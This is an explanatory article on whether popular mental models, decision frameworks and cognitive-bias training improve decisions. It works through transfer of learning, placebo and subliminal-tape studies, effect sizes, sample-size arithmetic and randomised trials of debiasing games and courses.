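# Do mental models and decision frameworks improve decisions? The evidence on reasoning training and self-improvement advice

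## What do mental models promise, and how could the promise be tested?

A mental model, in the popular sense, is a general concept that writers on decision-making recommend for thinking about many kinds of choice. A typical one is opportunity cost, which means that someone deciding whether to work overtime one evening should consider what else they could do with that time. Other models come from engineering (such as leaving a margin of safety), biology or military history. Advocates teach collections of these models in books, on websites and in paid courses, and promise that people who learn them will make better decisions.

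Mental models owe their popularity mostly to Charlie Munger, the American investor who was Warren Buffett's partner at Berkshire Hathaway. In April 1994 Munger told business students at the University of Southern California that isolated facts are useless unless they hang on a "latticework" of models. He said the models had to come from many disciplines, because a person with only one or two models will distort reality to fit them. He thought this was manageable, since 80 or 90 models would provide about 90 percent of what a person needs. The talk is in *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, a collection of Munger's speeches published by Stripe Press. The writer Shane Parrish later brought the idea to a much larger audience through his website, Farnam Street. Farnam Street's *Mental Models* now covers about 100 concepts in seven groups, under the headline "The Best Way to Make Intelligent Decisions".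 *Mental Models*, by the self-improvement author James Clear, likewise presents them as thinking tools for understanding life, making decisions and solving problems.

Psychologists also use the phrase "mental models" in a different sense. *Mistakes in Thinking about Cognitive Science and How to Reduce Them* (Johnson-Laird, 2024) summarises a theory that everyone reasons by constructing mental models of possibilities in the world, whether or not they have read any advice on thinking.

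Much of the popular material is about error. Munger listed some 20 principles in what he called the psychology of misjudgment. The usual term is cognitive bias, a systematic departure of judgment from a standard such as logic, probability or accuracy. Errors that fall evenly on both sides of the truth are not systematic and count only as noise. Confirmation bias, probably the best known, is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Debiasing is any attempt to reduce cognitive bias, whether by training people, giving them a procedure or changing how a choice is presented.

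In an essay on why people decide badly, Farnam Street tells readers that once they understand the world as it is, they "will begin to make better decisions almost immediately". It says these gains then compound into free time, less stress and a lead over the competition, and it presents mental models as the way to achieve them. This is a causal claim with a rough timescale, so it could be tested. Munger was more guarded. He ranked the elementary mathematics of probability among the most useful models of all, and said that it is not that hard to learn but hard to use routinely, almost every day.

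### A concept, a procedure and a course

People who sell mental models use the name for at least three different products, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Opportunity cost is a concept. It has no steps, and a person can know it without acting on it. A decision framework is a procedure, a set of steps or questions to follow when making a decision. The teaching guide *Defining Decision Quality* contains a typical example with six checks: is the problem clear, does the decider know what they want, do they have good alternatives, do they have the relevant information, have they weighed the alternatives against that information, and will they follow through? A training course is some hours of instruction, usually with exercises and feedback, that may teach concepts, procedures or both.

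Even if a four-hour course with a gifted teacher and 50 practice problems raises test scores, reading a 200-word entry on the same concept may not. Likewise, a failed course doesn't show that a checklist would fail, because people can look at a checklist while deciding and don't have to remember what is on it. Commoncog's *The Mental Model FAQ*, a critical guide on a business blog, divides the subject slightly differently, separating frameworks and thinking techniques from the unspoken understanding of a field that experts build through practice and that no list can convey.

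### A shop cuts its prices

Second-order thinking means asking what the consequences of an action will cause in turn. Farnam Street takes its version partly from the investor Howard Marks, who writes of "second-level" thinking. In *It's Not Easy* (2015), an Oaktree Capital Management memo to investors, the first-level thinker needs only an opinion, such as that a company's outlook is good and so its stock will rise. The second-level thinker also asks how likely that opinion is to be right, what everyone else expects, and whether the current price already reflects it.

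Farnam Street's *Second-Order Thinking* presents a simpler, everyday version centered on the question "And then what?" It advises readers to write down first-, second- and third-order consequences, to look ahead ten minutes, ten months and ten years, and in business to ask how employees, competitors, suppliers and regulators will respond. The term "second-order thinking" therefore covers both a concept, that consequences have consequences, and a procedure for writing them down.

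A hypothetical shop buys coffee at £7 a bag and sells 1,000 bags a week at £10, for a weekly margin of £3,000. The owner considers cutting the price to £9. The first effect would be to draw customers from the shop across the road. Sales would rise to 1,800 bags a week and, at £2 a bag, the weekly margin would rise to £3,600.

The rival then cuts its price to £9 as well, and most of the customers it lost go back. The lower price has attracted a few new coffee drinkers, so the first shop now sells 1,050 bags a week, but its weekly margin is £2,100, which is £900 less than before either shop cut its price. Every two weeks of matched prices cancel three weeks of the early gain. If the owner alone went back to £10, customers would move to the rival, so the owner may be stuck at £9.

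A price cut may still be very profitable if the rival's costs are too high for it to match the cut, or if it takes a year to react. Second-order thinking prompts the owner to ask how the rival will respond, but the answer depends on knowing something about the rival, so an owner could apply the model faithfully and still predict the wrong response.

### Five steps from lesson to outcome

A lesson in second-order thinking leaves the owner better off only if the owner learns the idea, remembers it, notices that it applies, lets it change the choice, and gets a better result from the changed choice. A researcher can measure something at each of these five steps.

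| Step | In the shop | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the idea | After the lesson, the owner can explain why a rival's reply matters | Scores on test problems straight after the lesson |
| Remembering it | Three months later the owner can still explain it | Scores on equivalent problems after the delay |
| Noticing that it applies | Sales are slow, a price cut looks tempting, and "And then what?" comes to mind with nobody prompting | Whether the owner brings up the rival on an unannounced test |
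| Letting it change the choice | The owner keeps the price at £10, or offers something the rival cannot copy | The prices the shop really charges |
| Getting a better result | The shop earns more than it would have earned otherwise | Profit over the next year, against the profit of comparable shops |

If four in five of the owners who reach each step get through it, about a third will complete all five steps (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If only half get through each step, 3 percent will complete all five. These rates are made up, but they show how a lesson can produce excellent results on the test at the end of the class and still do almost nothing for profits.

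Remembering is the simplest of the later steps to study. Retention is the share of a training effect that remains after a delay. If trained owners score 20 points higher than untrained owners on the day of the lesson and 10 points higher three months later, they have retained half the effect. Untrained owners have to be tested both times, because everyone may do better the second time they take a test.

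Noticing is harder, and the terms for discussing it come from research on education. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) distinguishes ordinary learning from transfer, which is the effect of learning in one context on performance in another. A pupil who gets the grammar right on an English test has learned it, and transfer occurs if the pupil also uses it in everyday speech. Near transfer is improvement on new problems that closely resemble the training problems, as when a garage mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine is much like those of older models. Far transfer is improvement on problems that differ from the training in subject, form or setting. Perkins and Salomon's example is a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or investment.

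A question about a bakery cutting the price of bread would test near transfer for an owner who learned second-order thinking from the coffee example. One of Farnam Street's own examples would test farther transfer. A salesman offers a company software that will lower its costs. A buyer who asks "And then what?" sees that the salesman will sell the software to every competitor too, and that the savings will end up with the customers. The structure closely matches the price war, but the surface details differ, since the company is buying instead of selling and nobody has mentioned a price cut. A question about whether a parent should pay a child for good marks would test even farther transfer.

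Perkins and Salomon concede that "near" and "far" are intuitive terms that resist exact definition. A later review, *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), sets out nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the old one, and argues that a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. So a report that a course "transferred" is hard to interpret without knowing how the test differed from the lesson.

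Perkins and Salomon also describe two routes by which transfer can happen. On the "low road", a familiar situation triggers a well-practised response, as when a car driver gets into a rented truck and finds the wheel and gearshift where they expect them. On the "high road", a person uses deliberate abstraction, stopping to ask what the general pattern is and searching for a principle that fits. Somebody who has read about 100 mental models once each has had little of the practice that the low road requires. They have to rely on the high road, which takes time and effort, and they have to remember to use it.

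An ordinary test hides this difficulty, because taking an exam at the end of a course on second-order thinking is itself a strong hint about what to use. An unannounced test removes that hint by measuring people when they do not know that the test is related to their training. A researcher might telephone the owners two months later, claiming to be from a trade magazine, and ask how they would respond to a slow season. Munger, as quoted by Commoncog, liked to get business students to agree that a higher price ordinarily means lower sales, then ask them when raising the price would increase sales. By his account, perhaps one student in fifty could name a case. The anecdote has no comparison group and the question was chosen to embarrass, but it illustrates how a person can know a rule well and still fail to use it.

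Even an owner who notices may not act, perhaps because the bank wants higher turnover this quarter or a partner has already printed the posters. Answers to a questionnaire about a hypothetical shop are therefore weaker evidence than the prices owners actually charge.

### Decision quality and outcome

Luck affects the last of the five steps. Decision quality means how well somebody chose given what they could have known at the time, not how the choice turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards as saying that "a decision is therefore a bet", and that the stakes and the odds determine whether it was a good one.

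In one of the cases they wrote for their experiments, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition so painful that he has had to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. If the 70 refers to those who survive, the operation offers a 92 percent chance of five more years and an 8 percent chance of losing ten, for an average gain of 3.8 years, as well as pain relief. Choosing surgery is defensible on those numbers, and it is just as defensible if the man dies during the operation, because nobody could have known beforehand whether he would survive.

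Luck can also make people's decisions look better than they were. *Defining Decision Quality* describes someone who saves nothing for years but can still pay for the damage when a tree falls on their car, because an inheritance arrived the day before.

Outcomes still provide some evidence about the quality of decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that when an observer has no idea what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first hint of a bad decision. They add that results can correct people's beliefs about the odds when similar decisions recur, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually reveals the proportion of red ones. One shop's profit after one price cut is therefore weak evidence of its owner's judgment, but the average profit of a thousand shops is much stronger evidence because good and bad luck largely cancel.

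To a degree, researchers can grade decisions directly instead of judging them by their outcomes. They can check whether people looked for evidence against their first idea, or whether their choice fits their own stated aims. They can also check calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If an owner is well calibrated, the rival will respond on about 70 percent of the occasions when the owner is 70 percent sure that it will. Studies of forecasting also use the Brier score, the squared error of probability forecasts, where lower is better. Whatever the measure, the grading standard has to come from outside the course being tested. If a course teaches six steps and the examiner awards marks for following them, trained people will score higher even if the steps are worthless.

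### Comparing like with like

Suppose the owner takes the course, leaves the price alone and has a good year. Nobody can observe whether the year would have been worse without the course. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016), a handout for managers, similarly points out that after a single decision we see the results of the alternative we chose but usually have no way to see what a rejected one would have brought.

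A comparison group can stand in for the missing year if its owners are similar to those who take the training. Owners who sign up for a course on decision-making are likely to be more careful, more ambitious or richer than those who don't, so they might have done better anyway. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning owners to the training or the comparison group by chance. If 400 owners all want the course and a coin toss decides who takes it, each group will get roughly equal numbers of careful owners, rich owners, and owners who differ in ways nobody thought to record. The groups then differ only by luck and by the training, and statisticians can calculate how much difference luck is likely to make.

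To compare results across studies that use different tests, researchers use a standardised effect size, written d or g. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out individual scores are. The two versions are nearly identical, but g includes a correction for small samples. Suppose trained owners average 66 out of 100 on a reasoning test, untrained owners average 60, and the standard deviation is 12 points.

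d = (66 − 60) / 12 = 0.5

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained owner does better than about 69 percent of untrained owners. The two groups overlap heavily, so many untrained owners outscore trained ones. A d of 0.5 also doesn't show whether a six-point difference on this test matters in practice. The same six points would give a d of 1 if the scores were half as spread out.

The number of participants matters as much as the size of the effect. With 200 owners in each group, the two averages would typically differ by about 1.2 points through chance alone, so a gap of six points is convincing. With only 20 in each group, the typical chance difference rises to nearly four points, and a six-point gap could easily be an accident.

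An effect on profits is much harder to detect than an effect on test scores. If the course adds £1,000 a year to the average shop's profit, and profits differ between shops by around £20,000, the effect is a d of 0.05. A researcher would need more than 6,000 shops in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. For the six-point gain on the test, 63 owners in each group would be enough.

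## Why do users feel that a framework works whether or not it does?

Simon & Schuster advertises more than 40 million copies sold of Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. Penguin Random House puts sales of James Clear's *Atomic Habits* at more than 25 million. These numbers measure popularity but don't measure how many buyers finished the books or whether anyone's decisions improved.

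Products that do nothing can sell well too. In 1987 Americans spent an estimated $50 million on subliminal self-help tapes, 10 percent more than the year before, according to *Subliminal Self-Help*, a chapter from National Academies Press. A typical tape played the sound of surf and gulls, and its maker claimed that inaudible suggestions underneath built confidence or cured a taste for junk food. A man from Maine wrote that he had found a new job and tripled his salary soon after the tape *Wealth and Prosperity* arrived. *Subliminal Self-Help* accepts that such customers are sincere, but psychologists who tested tapes of this kind did not find the advertised effects.

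### Remembering a worse starting point

People who say a framework has improved their decisions are comparing how they decide now with how they remember deciding before. Michael Conway and Michael Ross tested the accuracy of such memories in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). They asked students who wanted to study better to rate their own study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. After the course, both groups tried to recall their original ratings. The students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no such tendency.

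The course did not raise grades, but the trained students still expected better grades than the others did. Months later, they remembered their grades for that term as better than they had been.

Conway and Ross attribute this to how people reconstruct the past. Few of us can recall an old self-rating, so we start from how we are now and adjust for what we think has happened since. A student who believes that courses help will assume she was worse before. If she rated herself 5 out of 10 at both the start and the end, but remembers the first rating as a 4, she will think she improved by a point when her rating did not change.

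The same error can inflate a real benefit. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found that patients' improvement after hernia repair or keyhole gallbladder surgery looked larger when researchers relied on the patients' recall than when they measured symptoms before and after the operation.

People can also remember their starting point as better than they rated it at the time. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* describes 335 participants in technical courses for medical students, who rated their skills before the course and then rated those initial skills again afterward. The two ratings differed significantly for 23 of the 35 skills, and for 22 of those the later rating was higher. Perhaps the course showed the students that they had already known more than they feared. A remembered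 starting point is a poor substitute for one recorded at the time, and Conway and Ross could show that their students were mistaken only because they had the original ratings and the grades.

### Swapping the labels

Subliminal tapes are unusually well suited to studying belief because listeners cannot hear what is on them. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave 237 people commercial tapes sold to improve either memory or self-esteem. All the participants wanted the effect they thought they were getting. The researchers varied the labels independently of the contents, so some people spent a month listening to a self-esteem tape they believed was for memory, and others the reverse.

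Whatever its label, the memory recording did not improve memory more than the self-esteem recording did, and the self-esteem recording had no advantage for self-esteem either. Yet more than a third of the participants believed they had improved in the area named on the label.

Everyone's memory and self-esteem scores rose somewhat over the month. Greenwald and colleagues call this a nonspecific placebo effect, meaning an improvement that comes from believing in a treatment rather than from its content. Practice with the tests may account for part of the rise. In a six-week trial of memory exercises, *Working memory training in healthy young adults* found that several test scores rose about as much in people who had not trained as in those who had. Every participant in the tape experiment used a tape, so nobody knows how much the scores would have risen without one.

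Anthony Pratkanis of the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran a similar label swap with volunteers who listened to subliminal tapes for five weeks. Deseret News reported in *inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results study says* that the tapes had no effect on any of 14 tests.

In 1958 Canada's national broadcaster told viewers of a popular Sunday show that it would test subliminal persuasion. It did not reveal the message, "Phone Now", which it flashed on the screen 352 times. Telephone use did not increase. Nearly 500 viewers sent letters, and almost half of them said they had felt compelled to do something. Many reported an urge to eat or drink, probably because the programme had mentioned a famous experiment with hidden advertisements for popcorn and Coke, which later turned out to have been invented.

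National Academies Press adds two explanations, commitment and effort justification, that also apply to a book of mental models. A person who buys a tape called *Be More Popular* has decided to do something about being lonely, and that decision may lead to new friends even if the tape is blank. The chapter compares this with going to the beach every day for a month to meet people. Effort justification is the tendency to value things more when we have worked for them. Someone who has spent several weeks and some money on a method has a motive to find some change.

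The tape experiments show that buyers of books on decision-making would probably report benefits even if a concept like opportunity cost were useless. They don't show that it is useless, because the books, unlike the tapes, have contents a reader can use.

### Can expectation raise test scores as well?

So far, people's feelings about whether a framework works have mostly not matched the test results. Test scores are harder to distort than memories, but hoping that a framework works may still affect them.

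*Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects* describes how Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues at George Mason University investigated this in 2016. They put up two flyers on campus. One advertised a study of "brain training & cognitive enhancement", and the other mentioned only the course credits participants could earn. Fifty people signed up. They took two tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems, and then trained for an hour on a task in which they had to spot when a sound or image repeated one from several steps earlier. The next day they took two more intelligence tests.

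People who had answered the brain-training flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, according to the research summary in Bownds (2016), *placebo effects in brain training*. The others did not improve. An hour of practice is too short to make anyone more intelligent, and the two groups had done equally well on the training task itself, as Jarrett (2016) notes in *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*

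The experiment doesn't establish that the flyer alone produced the gains, because participants chose which flyer to answer. Those who picked the brain-training one believed more strongly that intelligence can grow, and they may have held that belief before they saw the flyer. Foroughi also said that the study tested placebo effects and left open whether brain training works.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have failed. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, report that in an earlier study they repeated the two-flyer design with the same number of people, making sure that both groups held similar beliefs about intelligence. Neither group improved. They then used a single enthusiastic poster to recruit 50 people, half of them convinced that intelligence can grow and half convinced that it can't. Fluid intelligence did not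 improve in either half.

*Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement* (Waltrip, 2020) used two similar flyers at Foroughi's own university and analysed 168 students. Scores fell from the first test to the second in both groups, and fell more in the group that had answered the brain-training flyer (d = −0.38). This strange result may reflect the students' lack of effort more than the flyers. They worked online for course credit, and the drop in both groups suggests that many had stopped trying.

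A stronger design assigns expectations at random. In *Expectation effects in working memory training*, Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022) led some participants to expect that training would improve their mental abilities and others to expect that it would worsen them. Everyone then completed several sessions of either memory training or a trivia game. Immediately afterwards, those who expected improvement did better across ten cognitive tests, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). It was no longer significant when the researchers explained the deception and retested everyone.

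Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) found that raising people's expectations did not improve their test performance. They had 140 people play a virtual-reality shooting game for ten minutes after watching a short video that either praised the mental benefits of action games or described the game as a break. Among people who had also taken a test beforehand, the video praising action games raised expectations, but those who saw it were no better at spotting targets across their field of view than those who saw the other video. Two earlier experiments that used Sudoku instead of the shooting game had produced conflicting results.

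On this evidence, expecting to improve sometimes raises test scores, but only slightly and perhaps not for long. There is much stronger evidence that it affects how much people believe they have improved. Researchers still have reason to give the comparison group something that seems equally promising, because even a small boost from expectation could be mistaken for a small effect of training.

### Enjoying a course and learning from it

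Course providers often ask for ratings on the last day. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (1997), by George Alliger and colleagues, combined the results of many studies of workplace training and found that trainees' satisfaction was only weakly related to what they learned. Asking people how useful the training was gave a somewhat better indication than asking how much they enjoyed it, but still not a good one.

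People can rate training highly even when many of them show no improvement in a skill it is meant to teach. *Learning to Learn* reports that 57 percent of participants in a learning-skills workshop for first-year medical students rated it excellent, and nobody rated it below good. When the students repeated a study-skills questionnaire ten months later, 41 percent scored higher than before the workshop on memory, 34 percent on note-taking and 25 percent on reading textbooks. Even these students may have improved for other reasons, since most people would learn something about studying from ten months of medical school.

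One reason for the gap is that people judge their learning partly by how easy the material feels. In an experiment by Northern and colleagues (2023), described in the Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning*, students who watched a fluently delivered lecture thought they had learned more than students who watched a less fluent one, but their test scores did not differ significantly. Popular books on thinking are usually very fluent. A good writer can explain opportunity cost in a page, with a memorable story, and leave readers feeling they have mastered it, but that feeling has little to do with whether the idea will come to mind next month.

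These judgments also influence word of mouth. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) points out that students rely on their own sense of how much they have learned when they rate a teacher or decide whether to recommend a course to a friend. If many recommendations rest on the same illusion, they are not much better evidence that the course works than a single one.

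### A bad quarter and a lucky streak

Even people who remembered their past accurately and had no expectations could be misled by when they started using a framework and by whose stories they had heard.

Suppose a manager makes 20 decisions each quarter, each with an even chance of turning out well, so that ten succeed on average. One quarter only six succeed. Luck alone will produce six or fewer successes about once every four years, but the manager is alarmed, buys a book on decision-making and applies it faithfully. Even if the book is worthless, the expected number of successes in the next quarter is still ten, and the manager has a 94 percent chance of getting more than six.

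One reason is regression to the mean. An unusually bad result is usually partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat, so the next result is likely to be closer to average. People look for help when things have gone badly, so whatever they try will often seem to work. Parong and colleagues list regression to the mean among the rival explanations for apparent gains from cognitive training. A comparison group accounts for this, because managers who had an equally bad quarter but didn't use the framework will tend to recover too.

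Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from those who succeeded, because the failures are out of sight. Suppose 1,000 investors adopt a framework that has no effect, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. After five years, about 31 of them will have beaten it every time. They can truthfully say that they used the framework and had five excellent years. Interviewers will seek out some of them, but not the other 969 or so, who used the framework just as carefully.

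Drawing on many disciplines may well have made Charlie Munger a better investor, but we can't tell from his career alone. We would need to know the average results of investors who read as widely and thought the same way, including those who lost their clients' money and never became well known.

### How many decisions would it take?

A careful user might try to avoid these problems by recording every important decision, tossing a coin to decide whether to use the framework on it, and later counting how many decisions turned out well with and without it. This would be a randomised trial with one participant, but one person probably makes too few important decisions for it to show whether the framework helps.

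Say that half of the user's decisions normally turn out well and that the framework raises this to 55 percent. That would be a valuable improvement. By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists, and accept a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. Those two conventions supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of decisions needed in each group:

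n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The second bracket represents luck, meaning the spread of good and bad results in the two groups. The last figure is the square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

The user therefore needs about 1,560 decisions with the framework and another 1,560 without it. At one decision a week, that would take 60 years. Few people make an important decision every week, and a person may choose a career, home or partner a few dozen times in a lifetime.

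Even with 50 decisions in each group, the results would be close to useless. About a third of users would see no gain from this helpful framework, or do worse with it. If the framework were worthless, nearly one user in five would still have honest, convincing records of a success rate at least ten percentage points higher with it.

Large effects take fewer decisions to detect. If a framework raised the success rate from 50 to 70 percent, a person would need only about 90 decisions with it and 90 without it to detect the improvement. People who make thousands of quick, similar judgments with clear results, such as weather forecasters, are also better placed to tell whether a framework helps. But most users of mental models can't tell from personal experience, and they can't rely on experts either, whose predictions of what will help people often differ from the measured effects. The practical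 solution is to pool the decisions of many people, as a trial does.

### What users can tell us

Users are still the best source on some questions, such as whether they enjoyed a book or found a procedure too tedious to finish. Tedium matters because a checklist that people abandon after a week can't help them for long, however well it works in a laboratory.

Users can also say what they do differently. *Examination of the Feasibility, Acceptability, and Efficacy of the Online Personalised Training* covers an online memory course for older adults. Of 154 participants, 131 answered a question about the most significant change in their lives since the course, and 120 of them described at least one change. Many named techniques the course had taught, such as recalling something at growing intervals or linking a new fact to a familiar one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that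 the course improved their memories. But someone who had learned nothing would have had trouble naming the techniques, so the answers are reasonable evidence that participants had started using them.

Testimony is most useful when it is specific enough to check. A user who says "I make better decisions now" could be making any of the errors above. If a shop owner says that asking "And then what?" led her to call the rival's supplier, and that she dropped a planned price cut because of what she heard, someone can check the phone records and the prices. Her account wouldn't show whether the shop earned more as a result, but it would show that the question came to mind at the right time and changed what she did.

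## Does teaching people about biases reduce their errors on tests?

Teaching people about biases usually improves their scores on tests of those biases, but the average gain in randomised trials is small. Researchers took decades to establish this because most early attempts failed.

### From warnings to coaching

Baruch Fischhoff's book chapter *Debiasing* (1982) compares attempts to remove a bias with destructive testing, in which engineers load a design until it breaks to find out where they can trust it. When psychologists succeed in removing a bias, people's judgment improves.

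Fischhoff ranked the methods from least to most demanding. For overconfidence, the first is to warn students that people misjudge how sure they should be. The second is to also tell them the direction of the error, which is that people are usually too sure. The third is feedback, such as showing a student that only 70 of the 100 answers she called certain were right. The fourth is extended training, with repeated feedback, coaching and strategies for avoiding the error.

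Warning people about biases and describing them did little. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which psychologists briefed people on biases and encouraged them to compensate, but they could not. It compares biases to optical illusions, which still fool people who know about them. This is reason to doubt that lists of biases help, since they rarely do more than warn and describe.

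Many researchers turned to changing the task instead of the person, a distinction that Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) also take from Fischhoff. For example, people tend not to see that replacing a car that gets 16 miles per gallon with one that gets 20 saves more fuel than going from 34 to 50. Gallons per 100 miles makes this obvious without any training, because the first change is from 6.25 to 5 and the second is from about 2.9 to 2.

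### A game about a missing neighbour

Interest in training revived partly because of the Iraq war. An official US inquiry found that intelligence analysts had discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The US intelligence community's research agency later paid for training against six biases that it thought affected all kinds of analysis. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested the resulting computer games and videos.

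In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime. The player makes decisions on limited evidence, such as how to test a hunch or what to conclude from a character's behaviour, and some of these decisions are disguised tests of bias. At the end of each of the three levels, experts explain the biases and give examples. The player then estimates how biased their decisions were, sees the actual result, and works through practice problems with immediate feedback. A second game covers three other biases and gives extra problems, up to 16 in all, to players who keep making mistakes.

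In the half-hour companion videos, a narrator defines each bias, actors demonstrate it, and the narrator suggests remedies such as considering alternative explanations. Viewers never make a judgment themselves, so they don't learn whether they would have made the same errors. The videos cover the lowest two of Fischhoff's four levels and add some strategies, while the games cover all four.

Two experiments in Pittsburgh, one for each set of three biases, produced usable laboratory results from 481 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either play the game or watch the video once. Everyone took a test before the training, another immediately afterwards and a third online 8 or 12 weeks later, with different questions each time. The table shows how far errors fell from the first test, as a standardised effect size (d).

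| Bias | Game, at once | Game, 8–12 weeks | Video, at once | Video, 8–12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error (blaming character and overlooking circumstances) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure or idea) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
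| Projection (assuming others think as one does) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These are large effects for an hour's training, and much of the improvement remained on the later test. The game beat the video at both later tests on four of the six biases, all except anchoring and representativeness. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched the wider literature for gains that last and carry over in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*.

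The videos were better than the games at teaching people to recognise biases and tell them apart. On a separate test of this skill, scored out of 100, the first video raised the average from 35 to 69, while the first game raised it from 36 to 59. Yet the people who had played the game made fewer biased judgments. Recognising confirmation bias in somebody else's story is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, and a book about biases mostly teaches people to recognise them.

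The experiments can't confirm that feedback explains the game's advantage, because the games also took twice as long as the videos and taught extra rules, such as that large samples are more reliable than small ones. In the first experiment, half the players completed only one level, and their overall bias fell about as much as that of players who finished. In *Debiasing Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge found that training based on watching others also reduced three of these biases, so people may not need to do all the practice themselves.

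A more serious problem is that everyone in the two experiments received some training. The figures in the table compare people with their own earlier scores, and some of them might have improved just from taking a similar test again. The figures are also probably larger than an ordinary d would be. Where Morewedge and colleagues give enough detail to check, they divided the average change by the spread of individual changes rather than the spread of individual scores, which makes an effect look larger when people's first and second scores are closely correlated.

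### What 54 trials found

The best estimate of what training does compared with no training comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (2025). Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, and combined 41 of the trials to estimate how much training reduced biased answers compared with a control condition. The average effect was g = 0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39.

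If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 puts the average trained student at about the 60th percentile of untrained students, up from the 50th without training. The interval runs from about the 56th to the 65th percentile. On a reasoning test with a standard deviation of 12 points, the gain is about three points. A randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained student about 57 percent of the time.

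Even this may overstate the benefit. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias. "Bias" here means a flaw in how researchers ran or reported a trial that could distort its result, such as losing more of the weak students from one group than from the other. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when trials that find an effect are more likely to get published.

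Publication bias is a concern because the trials were small, averaging about 200 participants, or 100 in each of two groups. At that size, a true effect of 0.26 would reach statistical significance less than half the time, because the measured effect would have to be about 0.28 or more. If researchers had published only significant results, almost every published trial of average size would have overstated the benefit.

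*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the review team's fuller account for Springer Nature Communities, reports that educational games outperformed lectures and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one. Michael Noetel, the senior researcher, told EducationHQ that the classic university lecture was "almost the worst-case scenario" because the audience makes no judgments and gets no feedback (*National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight*).

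Overconfidence was one of the easier biases to reduce. Ghassani Swaryandini suggests why in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025): people keep believing that a home repair will take only a weekend because nobody tells them otherwise and they remember the times they were right. Feedback can correct this fairly directly.

The published abstract is more cautious about methods and says that researchers still need to identify the most effective ones. A trial of a game and a trial of a lecture may also differ in their students, their tests and the biases they cover.

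The most intensive training can have much larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 students in other philosophy courses at the same university. The class taught five rules, including ignoring sunk costs and considering opportunity costs. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. In one, a person who can keep one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the others. Once students had committed to the rule, they spent the rest of the semester on harder cases. When they got one wrong, the teacher might ask whether it was like the envelope case.

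Before and after the course, students rated how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7. On the sunk-cost question, where the right answer was 1, the trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5. The effects on four of the five rules ranged from d = 0.91 to 2.01. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. Most students already rejected that belief before the course. Trained students still accepted sound arguments about as readily as before, so they had not become suspicious of everything.

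However, students chose their own courses, and the test used the same single question for each rule before and after. Self-selection alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change during the semester. But one question in a familiar format is a fairly easy test for people who have spent months practising the rule.

### Can training reduce confirmation bias?

The 54-trial review describes confirmation bias as "almost impossible to budge", yet the game reduced it substantially. These findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The review compared trained people with a control group, while the game's large effects are changes from people's own earlier scores. The game experiment's only randomised comparison is between the game and the video. The game's advantage over the video on confirmation bias was about 0.8 standard deviations immediately and 0.35 eight weeks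 later, according to a rough calculation from the published statistics that allows for differences on the first test.

The results for representativeness conflict in the same way. Swaryandini and colleagues list it among the biases that seemed difficult to overcome, but it fell more than any other bias in the game experiments. So the disagreement probably comes more from how the studies worked than from anything peculiar to confirmation bias.

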